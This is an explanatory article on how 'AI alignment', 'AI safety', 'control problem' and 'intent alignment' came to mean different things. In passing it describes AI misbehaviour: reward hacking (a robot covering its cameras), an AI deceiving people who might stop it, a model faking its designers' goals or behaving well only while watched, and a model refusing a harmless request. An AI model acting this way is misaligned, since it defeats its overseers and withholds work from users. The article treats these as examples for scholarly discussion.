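# New names for catastrophic-risk research after "AI alignment" broadened

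## How AI alignment got its name and how the name widened

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what a person or group intends or values. The researchers who brought the phrase into use in the mid-2010s cared mostly about future systems so capable that people could not stop them if they pursued the wrong thing. Today the phrase also covers ordinary product work, such as getting a chatbot to follow instructions and stop inventing facts. Some people who still work on the original problem have therefore proposed other names for it, including "AI existential safety" and the deliberately blunt "AI notkilleveryoneism".

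All of these names rely on two older terms. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. That loss includes outcomes where people survive but an AI system permanently runs the world in their place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002.

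It is also the half that critics dislike. In *AI Safety, Explained*, a hostile history of the field, Torres (2026) interprets the lost "potential" as a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans, and an "aligned" superintelligence as one that delivers it. Some of the founders hoped for something like that. But a person can want to prevent extinction without sharing that hope, and the arguments over names have mostly been about extinction and loss of control.

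### Friendly AI and the control problem

The first name was Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), had chosen it by September 2000 for a document he planned as a small companion to a longer paper on how to program a superhuman AI. In his announcement of 18 April 2001, *“Friendly AI” appears at last!*, he said the first version was 740 kilobytes, more than twice the size of the rest of the paper.

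In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" to mean benevolent and tried to describe the design that would produce a benevolent mind. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the same spring, defines a Friendly AI as one that takes actions that are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The institute also wanted the benevolence to last while the AI improved itself, which is much harder than making an AI that starts out benevolent. The capital F distinguished the technical term from ordinary friendliness, though only in writing.

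Bostrom supplied the next name, "the control problem", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It refers to how the people who build a superintelligent system could keep it from acting against them. He sorted the possible answers into two groups, limiting what the system can do and shaping its goals. The second group is roughly what people later called alignment, and Wikipedia's editors changed their term for it from "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020.

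The term "control" stayed in use. Paul Christiano, a theorist who later led alignment research at OpenAI, still preferred "AI control" in 2016, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell used "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

### AI safety as a deliberately broad term

The fullest account of what happened next comes from a participant, David Krueger, in two posts, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* and *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. Krueger is an AI professor and a former research director at UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, and he now runs a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. The posts are almost certainly from 2026, because his author page on the discussion forum LessWrong listed neither on 28 November 2025, and on 9 April 2026 it had both at the top, above several other posts newer than November. Krueger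 is giving his own version of a dispute in which he takes a side, but parts of it can be compared with what other people wrote at the time.

According to Krueger, people who worried about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject respectable. Most AI researchers then thought the worry was silly, but the broader term grouped it with problems that engineers took seriously, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

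His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues. The paper is about accidents in machine learning, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that results when designers specify the wrong objective, are not careful enough about the learning process, or make another implementation error. In passing, it equates reducing accident risk with what public discussions call "AI safety". The definition applies regardless of how capable the system is or how many people it could hurt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) puts the literature behind the paper at 170 works, from which Amodei and colleagues drew a short list of problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

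There are five problems on the list, and the illustrations come from a household cleaning robot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells most of them:

- A robot with a reward for speed breaks valuable objects as it rushes about (a negative side effect).
- A robot with a reward for seeing no mess drops a towel over its own cameras (reward hacking).
- Nobody can label every object in a house, so the robot has to judge when it may throw something away and when it must ask (scalable oversight).
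- While it tries out quicker ways to mop, it must not put the mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- What it has learned in one place may fail in another (robustness to distributional change).

Someone who fears superintelligence can read each of the five problems as a small model of a catastrophe. A machine that tampers with its own reward, for example, is much more worrying when it is cleverer than its owners. The same problems can also be read as practical ones for people who build cleaning robots. *Revisited* took something like this practical view in 2024, matching three of the five problems with a real-world case each.

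The paper is consistent with Krueger's claim about motive, which he offers only as his own view. It is equally consistent with the authors sincerely believing that small and large accidents have the same causes, in which case the breadth was a technical judgment and the respectability was a bonus. The effect on the meaning of "AI safety" is easier to establish. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) opens its section on the subject by stating that AI safety focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The next sentence presents the five problems as ones for "current and future AI", and a few lines later a cleaning robot knocks over a vase. The passage uses both senses of the term without marking the change.

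People tried to fix this by distinguishing "short-term" from "long-term" safety. Krueger objects that these terms grouped research on fairness and accountability with crash avoidance, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. He also objects that the terms implied existential risk was far off, which he never believed.

The term's breadth led people to adopt it without necessarily sharing the concern about catastrophic risk. Yarin Gal, who served as a research director at UK AISI alongside Krueger, used "AI safety" for his own work and left out the word "existential".

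### The turn to alignment

"Alignment" came into use over the same years. The usual starting point is a November 2014 essay in which Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". Two researchers had used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but hardly anyone cited it. MIRI staff picked up Russell's phrase, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Christiano was using it in 2016. Russell moved on to other phrases, including "provably beneficial AI", so the word spread largely through people who borrowed it from him.

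MIRI had its own reason to want a new word. It had always intended "Friendly AI" to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct, but "Friendly" suggested that the only task was to load the right values into the machine. "Alignment" was attractive because it sounded neutral and committed its users to little. This also left room for disagreement about what the word covered, and MIRI began to disagree with Russell and Christiano about that almost at once.

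The word then spread through the small community working on the problem. Christiano's blog, originally called "AI Control", was called "AI Alignment" by 2018. In April 2018 the researcher Rohin Shah started an alignment newsletter, and that July the Alignment Forum opened for technical discussion. Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020.

For researchers who had seen "AI safety" expand to cover cars and cleaning robots, "AI alignment" had the advantage that few outsiders used it. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in part one, that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk, but that "AI alignment" was now more popular and referred more specifically to that risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* similarly describes how, for most of the 2010s, many people working with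 AI saw alignment as something they might have to get right on the first try or face extinction. That association suited the people using the term, but by the time Krueger submitted his thesis, OpenAI was already testing the products that would end the association.

### Instruction tuning and the product sense of the word

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the forerunner of ChatGPT and a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. It continued whatever a user typed and did not reliably follow instructions. Krueger gives the example of a list that pairs "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange" and breaks off after "Apple". GPT-3 would fill in "Pomme", but a plain request for a translation might not work. OpenAI addressed this with instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to carry out requests. People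 wrote examples of good responses, other people ranked the model's outputs from better to worse, and Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used the rankings to train the model again. The evaluators preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This was a striking result for a company that sells access to models, since the preferred model was less than a hundredth of the size. OpenAI made the tuned models, under the name InstructGPT, the default for its customers, and described them as the first application of its alignment research to its product.

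The term "alignment" spread with the product. On 27 January, a report in Fortune (2022) used "alignment problems" to describe GPT-3's tendency to veer into descriptions of violence and to make things up. Both are real defects, but neither has an obvious connection with the end of humanity. Krueger recalls that questions other researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI "almost overnight", and that those researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting LLMs to do what we want. He thinks the word had previously meant getting them to *want* to do what we want. In that older sense, when a model fails at a task because it lacks the ability, the failure is not an alignment failure.

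Using the name this way had some justification, because the people who tuned GPT-3 were alignment researchers, and a machine that fails to do what its user means is a small version of what they had worried about all along. But an engineer could now do work called alignment, and get measurable results, without ever thinking about superintelligence. Krueger's memory and one magazine report give a plausible cause for the spread of this usage, and the dates fit, but they don't show how fast it spread.

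### Full circle

Krueger opens part one with a researcher who recently told him that he did work on a certain topic in the field, "but I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Five years earlier, Krueger says, the same person might have said the opposite, because people who worried about rogue superintelligence used the word "alignment", while those who wanted a respectable distance from them used "safety". "AI safety" is now shorthand for existential safety again, though it still covers much more, as the International AI Safety Report shows. Krueger adds that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have used the association of "safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction, and that some organizations have switched to "AI security" as a result.

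Other people's writing fits this circle less neatly. In July 2023, a year and a half after InstructGPT became the default, Snoswell (2023), in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, still used the words in their older senses. Writing for The Conversation, he counted bias, misuse and labor exploitation as concrete safety issues and criticized Silicon Valley for viewing safety through the "speculative lens" of alignment. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, teaching material for newcomers, warns that "AI safety" sounds like accident prevention in general, while many researchers use it more narrowly. So the two words probably never changed places on any particular date. Different groups used them with different pairs of meanings at the same time, and what a listener understood depended on which group had taught them the words.

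People who work on catastrophic risk see the broadening of "alignment" as a practical loss. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a LessWrong post of 31 March 2026, argues that AI companies now use the word for systems that do approximately what people ask, a much easier goal than building minds that would still be safe if they became generally superhuman. In the comments, one reader called the move away from "Friendly" a mistake that had made it easier to drift toward "small and local solutions". Another replied that people would have confused "Friendly" with the everyday word or deliberately watered it down.

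In the meantime, researchers add qualifiers to "alignment". In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly backed a colleague who had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports that Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". Ten years earlier, "for superintelligence" would have been close to redundant among his colleagues. Without that qualifier, someone who says "I work on alignment" may be trying to prevent human extinction or teaching a chatbot to keep its answers short, and the listener has to ask which. The later names were attempts to remove this ambiguity.

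## Whether alignment ever meant preventing catastrophe

No early definition of "alignment" limited it to keeping AI from killing everyone, though many complaints about the word's broadening assume that it once meant only that. The early definitions came from people who worried about catastrophe and mostly had superintelligent machines in mind. But they defined the word by what a well-made AI would do, which includes much more than leaving people alive.

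### Four early definitions

In *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell (2014) worried about machines that are very good at maximizing a utility function, the formula that scores how desirable each outcome is. The designer supplies the formula, and it may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. The machine then delivers exactly what the designer asked for, as in the story of King Midas. Russell thought a highly capable machine could do irreversible harm this way, but he wanted researchers to solve the problem even for "relatively unintelligent" systems that work around people.

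He again gave both catastrophic and everyday reasons for the research in his answer to Edge's 2015 annual question. He wrote that mismatched values might cause "species-ending problems" if machines became more capable than humans. He also gave a "much more immediate reason", which was that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system. In his example, a robot watches its owner make coffee and learns that coffee is sometimes desirable, without coming to want any itself. Later, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explained that he meant "value" in the technical sense, which covers the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise".

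MIRI's definition dates from the same year as Russell's essay. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They wanted a formal way to specify beneficial goals, and an agent that would stick to the goals it was given and help its programmers correct the mistakes its first version was bound to contain. Their aim was to prevent catastrophe. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default a superintelligent agent would have reason to take resources that people are using and to deceive anyone who might stop it.

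In *AI alignment*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) used "alignment" for the whole field of research on how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He called both "advanced" and "good" placeholders for complicated ideas still under debate. The field even included arguments about how fast an AI would gain abilities once it passed certain thresholds. Russell's value alignment problem was its main subproblem.

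The entry also gives Yudkowsky's reasons for rejecting two rival names. "Control problem" sounded adversarial to him, as if the rocket already pointed in a bad direction and somebody had to wrestle with it. "AI safety", he thought, made safety sound like an extra. He wrote that nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down, and that pointing an AI in the right direction should likewise be part of the ordinary job of building one.

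Bostrom treats his control problem as a principal-agent problem, according to a chapter summary published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies. Such problems arise when you hire someone whose interests differ from yours and who knows things you don't. An AI project has an ordinary problem of this kind between its sponsors and its engineers. The control problem is between the people running the project and the AI, so success is judged by what those people want.

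The table illustrates the differences with invented cases, showing whether each would count as a failure of alignment or, in Bostrom's terms, of control.

| Case | Russell | Soares and Fallenstein | Yudkowsky (Arbital) | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A present-day chatbot misleads its user | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A superintelligence kills everyone against its builders' wishes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
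| A superintelligence kills everyone on its builders' orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A superintelligence hurts nobody but swindles its builders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A well-meaning superintelligence starts a war through political misjudgment | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

All four definitions count the swindle as a failure, so they are all wider than preventing extinction. Bostrom's is also narrower in one respect, because it treats an obedient machine with murderous owners as under control. Only Russell's covers the chatbot, so the product sense of "alignment" has some support in the essay that people usually credit with starting the modern usage.

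### Christiano's argument that there was no lost meaning

Christiano replied on a forum to someone who had written that the goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone. He said that "there was no time when alignment meant" that, and went through the uses he knew. He noted that Russell's and MIRI's definitions were both broader, although he thought MIRI had defined the word only for AI smarter than humans.

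His own past terminology was further evidence. He had earlier used "AI control" to mean getting an AI to try to do what you want, the narrower idea that he later called intent alignment. He switched to "AI alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI, who offered it as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. That problem is also broader than preventing AI from killing everyone.

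Christiano was much harsher about the Arbital definition, which he called "absolutely terrible". If alignment is whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, nobody can tell what belongs to it without first settling which work will help. AI ethics, making systems more capable, and work on sharing the benefits fairly would each belong if they led to better outcomes. Most researchers think their own work makes AI better for the world, so nearly all of them could call it alignment. He concluded that people who define it this way "cannot complain about linguistic drift".

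He thought the community had been bad at defining its words and had slipped disputed empirical claims into its definitions, rather than that outsiders had corrupted a pure term. He had some sympathy for the joke name "AI notkilleveryoneism", but very little for Yudkowsky's complaints that the term had drifted.

His claim about the definitions is hard to dispute, because anyone can read them. The claim that Arbital's writers forfeited the right to complain is a little too strong. Their definition still applies only to "sufficiently advanced" machines, which GPT-3 was not. Under it, an engineer who tunes a chatbot can call the work alignment only by arguing that it will carry over to much more capable systems. People disagree about whether it will, so the definition can't settle whether the engineer is doing alignment, which was Christiano's main complaint about it.

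Another commenter objected to defining alignment by outcomes for a different reason. In the commenter's example, an AI assigns trains to tracks and can detect the trains but nothing else on the rails. If alignment requires good outcomes, whether this AI is aligned depends on whether a person happens to be standing on the rails. The commenter argued that it should not, because the AI has no way to know whether anyone is there.

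The commenter Christiano was answering conceded that "AI alignment" had probably never referred only to existential risk, but said that on LessWrong it had usually been about existential risk. Bostrom's definition mentions only harm to the project's interests, but he gave it while discussing existential risk and did not have gender bias in mind. The commenter then retreated to the smaller claim that some of what OpenAI calls alignment is really capability work, such as getting GPT to understand and follow instructions.

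Christiano agreed that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability, but said that training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. If Bostrom's term "the control problem" refers only to superintelligence, then either nobody does control research today, or people do it because they judge that work on present systems will help later. Others can dispute that judgment, so appealing to Bostrom's context leads back to the same argument about what is relevant.

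### Wei Dai's argument that the broad sense came first

Christiano's narrow sense may not have been the original one either. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, argued that "AI alignment" began as a broad and imprecise term, and that much of the later confusion arose when Christiano gave it a narrower meaning. Dai cited the Arbital entry, a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, and a 2017 post in which Vladimir Slepnev counted strategic research on social, economic and political issues among the approaches to alignment.

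Christiano thought two of these examples supported his own reading. In the talk, Yudkowsky speaks of a robot whose utility function is misaligned with ours, and the subproblems are all about giving an agent the right goals. Slepnev also defined the subject as making sure a future AI has goals aligned with humanity's. However, Christiano had misread the date of the Arbital entry, and he agreed that its broad usage came before his own. He still accepted only that some people had used the phrase broadly, not that it had clearly had a broad meaning.

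The date is less certain than this concession suggests. The entry is dated 26 March 2015, with an update on 27 January 2017, and Dai could not easily retrieve the 2015 version. He had a screenshot of a January 2017 edit with the broad definition already in place. This makes the broad sense at least as old as Christiano's switch, but it doesn't establish whether the 2015 version included it.

Other texts from MIRI's side support both readings. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, published a grant summary that describes the "AI alignment problem" as how to make powerful future systems behave in ways reliably aligned with human interests. Less than seven months later, Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, described the problem as aligning smarter-than-human AI with its operators' goals, which is closer to Bostrom's and Christiano's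 usage. Human interests and operators' goals conflict whenever an operator wants something harmful. LessWrong's wiki still had Arbital's broad wording in Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* after an update in February 2025.

Dai wanted people to return to the broad definition, or to say "AI x-safety" where that would be too confusing. His broad sense covers many kinds of work on very advanced AI. The product sense, which spread with ChatGPT, covers only a few kinds of work but applies to any AI. If Dai is right about the order of events, a tuned chatbot was still not a central case of alignment in 2017, although the word's meaning had begun to shift among the people who introduced it well before instruction tuning gave anyone else a reason to use it.

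### What the definitions, the people and the examples were about

"Alignment used to be about catastrophe" can mean that the word's definition was about catastrophe, that the people using it worried about catastrophe, or that their examples involved superintelligence. The texts contradict the first reading.

The sources strongly support the claim that these researchers worried about catastrophe. Soares and Fallenstein warned that a system not aligned with human interests could cause catastrophic damage. Bostrom, whom Agar (2016) quotes in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, considered existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence. Agar tells readers to understand this as human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's term. Russell shared the worry, but he was also thinking about household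 robots.

The claim about examples is mostly true. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the collection that includes Russell's coffee robot, wrote that the issues that matter concern superintelligence, because most of the value at stake lies there. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems they thought normal AI research would not otherwise study. That choice of priorities comes closer than anything else in these texts to excluding product work, but they kept it separate from the definition. Even they opened their technical discussion with a small example, in which a program assigned to design an oscillator instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

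In 2016, a listener could safely assume that a person who talked about "AI alignment" was worried about superintelligence, but only because few outsiders used the phrase. The assumption became unsafe as the phrase spread, and going back to any of the early definitions would not make it safe again.

### The claim of safety engineering

Engineers who assess aircraft, vehicles and weapons used the word "safety" long before AI researchers did, and some of them object to equating safety with alignment. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that alignment is not even a subset of safety.

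She starts from a common definition of value alignment, that developers should design AI systems whose goals and behavior they can assure will match human values. In engineering, a system requirement is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy someone's intent or needs. Intent and needs are subjective human values, so value alignment is a kind of system requirement. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, the environment or property. Engineers work out what is needed for safety by asking what harm the system could do even while it meets its requirements.

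Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car gets into the appropriate lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, traveling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. A car could reach the correct lane every time and still cause crashes. Khlaaf says that confusing the two kinds of requirement has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety" by treating evidence that a system does what they intended as evidence that it is safe.

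This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's remark about bridges. He wanted safety to be part of building an AI properly, while Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment however good the intentions are. She has the stronger case on engineering practice, where a standard for assessing the hazards of whole systems, MIL-STD-882E, already exists. Her argument is also strong against any definition of alignment that measures an AI by its operator's intent, as Bostrom's does. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's definition, which requires a good outcome, because a system that injures bystanders has not produced one.

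Khlaaf holds that safety must cover harm that comes from the intent itself, but not every field uses the word that way. A researcher in the LessWrong debates over these terms noted that nuclear weapons safety does not include preventing a deliberate, authorized launch. By analogy, he argued, if someone ordered an AGI to kill everyone and it obeyed, that would not be a failure of AGI safety, though he admitted that this sounds odd.

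*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering excludes some projects that would count on the simpler view that AI safety is research aimed at preventing harm from AI. Even if safety engineers are right that AI researchers should adopt their methods, that alone does not entitle them to decide what the field includes.

The engineers' complaint has persisted. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already argued that safety emerges from how a system's components interact, which leaves a gap between aligning a system's values and managing its behavior after deployment. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) applies the point to defense, where AI labs propose replacing traditional safety assessments with broad tests of a model's capabilities, including for systems that help select targets. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*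 (2026) finds a similar problem in "alignment safety cases", the structured arguments people now write to show that an advanced AI system is safe enough. It argues that these cases are less effective because they depart from many of the basic methods of safety-critical engineering.

### Whether extinction can claim the word "safety"

People who study bias and discrimination have a different objection. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) faults most of the labels in the debate. "Near term" belittles work on problems that will last for the foreseeable future. Using "safety" only for the risk of extinction implies that a biased system is not a safety matter for the people it discriminates against. "Alignment" can be a euphemism for harms that people would otherwise describe more bluntly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats a more serious charge from Gebru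 and Torres (2024) that describing misaligned AI as a danger to human survival helps the companies building it evade accountability.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, responds to the critics from the AI safety side. A mathematician who says his heart is mostly in AI safety, he uses the term for work that focuses on existential risk, which is the usage the critics dislike. He sees the difference between the two fields as mostly one of emphasis. The complaint he takes most seriously is that talk of extinction takes attention and money from present harms. He cites two preliminary studies that suggest otherwise, though he calls neither conclusive. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after extinction warnings filled the news in spring 2023. The other was an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety concerns showed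 more support for dealing with ethics problems.

Both findings, if they hold up, are about attention, which is a separate issue from the objection to the label. AI ethics could gain funding from the publicity while people still talked as if discrimination had nothing to do with safety. Christiano's suggestion in the forum exchange addresses that objection more directly. He thought it reasonable to use "AI safety" for reducing the risk of harm from AI in general and "AI existential safety" for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. Bias would then remain a safety issue, and people working on extinction would use the more specific term.

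## Intent alignment

Intent alignment is the property of an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. Christiano defined it in a blog post of 7 April 2018, where he called it simply "alignment" and wrote that an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He had no strong view on whether the problem of building such an AI should be called "alignment", but he thought it needed its own name to distinguish it from problems such as working out what humans want.

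### Motives and mistakes

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help H, the person they work for. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect that H would hate. Christiano still calls the assistant aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

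"Trying to do what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* and *de re*. Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, A must be trying to do the particular thing H wants, which is to buy oranges, so A fails. On the *de dicto* reading, A only needs to have "do what H wants" as its aim, which it does, even though it is mistaken about which fruit H prefers. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so honest mistakes don't count as misalignment.

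An AI aligned in this sense could still make terrible mistakes, such as being wrong about morality or building an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. Rohin Shah defended the definition in the comments. He divided getting good behavior from an AI into motivation and competence, and argued that a well-motivated AI could blunder but was much less likely to cause human extinction. On this view, the definition covers the most urgent part of the problem.

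Wei Dai found the division useful but did not think all the urgent problems fell under motivation. A sincere AI could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical arguments. Dai worried that classing such failures as "competence" would make them seem less important. Christiano partly agreed. He had written that he preferred the narrow definition because it left out less urgent problems, but he now said he shouldn't have written that, since a definition is a bad way to settle research priorities.

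Dai also suggested "AI motivation" as the name for the narrow idea, so that "alignment" could stay broad. Christiano objected that the name sounded like the study of what motivates AIs, and that people would think it anthropomorphized them. "Intent alignment", the name that eventually caught on, can also seem to anthropomorphize AIs.

### Why researchers added "intent"

Other researchers were using "intent alignment" by November 2020. Christiano used it in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP. When asked what alignment was, he began with "alignment" and then corrected himself to "a little bit more specifically, we could say intent alignment".

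Dai had described the confusion that such a qualifier prevents. If someone writes that they are cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment, a reader who knows the word from MIRI takes them to be optimistic about making advanced AI turn out well, which is a much larger task. One participant in the later forum debates had given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" the same way and recommended saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference mattered.

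People can also work on the narrower problem without first agreeing about which outcomes are good. For example, two researchers with opposite politics can both study whether a model is trying to do what its operator asked. This is not possible under Arbital's broad definition, which was Christiano's main complaint about it.

The narrow term also let Christiano discuss other dangers separately. He told Filan that alignment failures made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He was also scared that AI might change how people deliberate about what they want, but he did not call this an alignment problem. People could end up content with values they would once have rejected, and nobody outside would be able to tell them to try again.

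The definition still involves some ethics, because "wants" needs interpreting. Christiano meant a hard-to-define idealization of H's wants rather than H's passing wishes, and he called this part of the definition even more problematic than "trying". Anyone who builds an intent-aligned AI has to decide how far it should look past what the operator says. An AI that looks far enough past it is judging what is good for the operator.

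### Value alignment and behavior alignment

*Value alignment*, in the sense that contrasts most clearly with intent alignment, means that an AI does what it morally ought to do. This is the last of six possible targets that DeepMind's Iason Gabriel lists, and *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* reproduces the list. The other five are a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences and well-being. The post also quotes a summary by Cullen O'Keefe that treats all five as kinds of intent alignment, because each concerns the relation between an AI and its principal, the person it acts for. This seems too broad, since an AI that locks away its owner's cigarettes may serve the owner's well-being without trying to do anything the owner wants.

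*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes *behavior alignment* as the problem of creating an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants. It presents intent alignment as one way to divide that problem into two steps, first making the agent intend to do what the human wants and then making it competent enough to succeed. This is attractive, according to the paper, because the agent's errors would then come from mistakes rather than malice.

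They compare this with a second approach, in which designers specify an objective that captures what people want and then train the system to optimize it. The objective could even be "try to assist the human". But if the designers specify it slightly wrong, the trained agent will do whatever the faulty objective rewards, which may have little to do with assisting the human.

### Hubinger's division of impact alignment

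Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, placed the term in a larger scheme that starts from *impact alignment*. An agent has this if it takes no actions that "we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". He then gave two conditions that are together meant to guarantee it:

- Intent alignment: the best possible way of pursuing the agent's apparent objective would be impact aligned.
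- Capability robustness: the agent performs well on that objective, even in situations unlike its training.

The apparent objective is the one that an ideal observer would infer from the agent's behavior. Hubinger further divided intent alignment into two parts. *Outer alignment* means that the designers train the system on an objective that would produce good results if a model pursued it perfectly. Training a model to maximize paperclips fails this requirement. *Objective robustness* means that the system comes to pursue something compatible with the training objective. A model lacks it if it learned some other goal and only pretends to share its designers' goal.

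These definitions keep Christiano's separation of aims from abilities but change the standard. Christiano asks what the operator wants, while Hubinger asks whether an agent that pursued its objective perfectly would do anything "we", meaning humans, would judge to be bad. In a commenter's example, a weak robot that aims to beat you at chess only looks for good moves, but a much stronger one with the same aim might drug your tea. By Hubinger's definition, the weak robot already has the wrong objective.

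A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* doubted that intent alignment and capability robustness together guarantee impact alignment. A well-meaning AI researcher might build a catastrophically dangerous system without realizing it. The scheme implies that this researcher lacks capability robustness, but the reviewer could not see in what sense. Hubinger could answer that accidentally ending the world is poor performance at almost any decent goal, but his definition doesn't specify how well an agent must perform.

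### Aimability and goalcraft

The 2023 post *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposed replacing "alignment" with two new words. *Aimability* means creating AI systems that do what their creator, owner or user intends, "whether or not that thing is good or bad". *Goalcraft* means creating goals that would lead to the best outcomes. In Twitter polls reported in the post, people split about evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant.

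Aimability is close to intent alignment, but it concerns what a system does, so it includes the competence that Christiano left out. The author's main concern was goalcraft. The author argued that because the field had no word for it, researchers were drawn to aimability, where they could quickly show an improvement on some measure and publish a paper. That might leave the choice of a superintelligence's goals to whoever built one first. The author compared the combined field to a subject called "Gud Car Studies" that grouped engine designers with people who program navigation systems.

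The comparison assumes that engines and routes are separate problems. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, disputes this for AI. A training method might make some goals easy to specify and others nearly impossible, so choosing a method would partly decide the goal. Kenton and colleagues report a similar doubt from Gabriel, who points out that the data needed for different targets differ in cost and reliability. Both arguments show that a finished method for aiming AI may not work equally well for every goal, which weakens the claim that intent alignment is neutral about values. Neither shows that the two problems can't be studied separately for a while.

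### Four test cases

The table applies three of these definitions to invented cases.

| Case | Christiano's intent alignment | Hubinger's intent alignment | Behavior alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misunderstands a request and does the wrong thing | Aligned | Aligned, if its objective is harmless | Not aligned |
| A model understands a harmless request and refuses | Not aligned with the user | Depends on its objective | Not aligned with the user |
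| A model faithfully serves a murderous operator | Aligned with the operator | Not aligned | Aligned with the operator |
| A model behaves well only while observed | Not aligned | Not aligned, if its objective is harmful | Aligned only while observed |

A claim that a model is "intent aligned" needs to specify with whom, because a model may serve several people who want different things. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that alignment training often makes an AI refuse a user with malicious aims. In Christiano's sense, such a model is misaligned with the user and aligned with the company that trained it to refuse.

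Anthropic has tried to answer this question for its own Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. According to the text in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses that deploy the model), and users. If they disagree about safety, Anthropic's legitimate decision-making processes have the final say. Yet the constitution also counts an illegitimate seizure of power by Anthropic among the worst catastrophes. If an Anthropic executive ordered Claude to help with a coup and Claude refused, it would be disobeying the executive but trying to do what the company had already said it wanted.

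*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. Christiano's definition does not include criteria for deciding who is legitimate, so whoever builds the model has to settle that separately.

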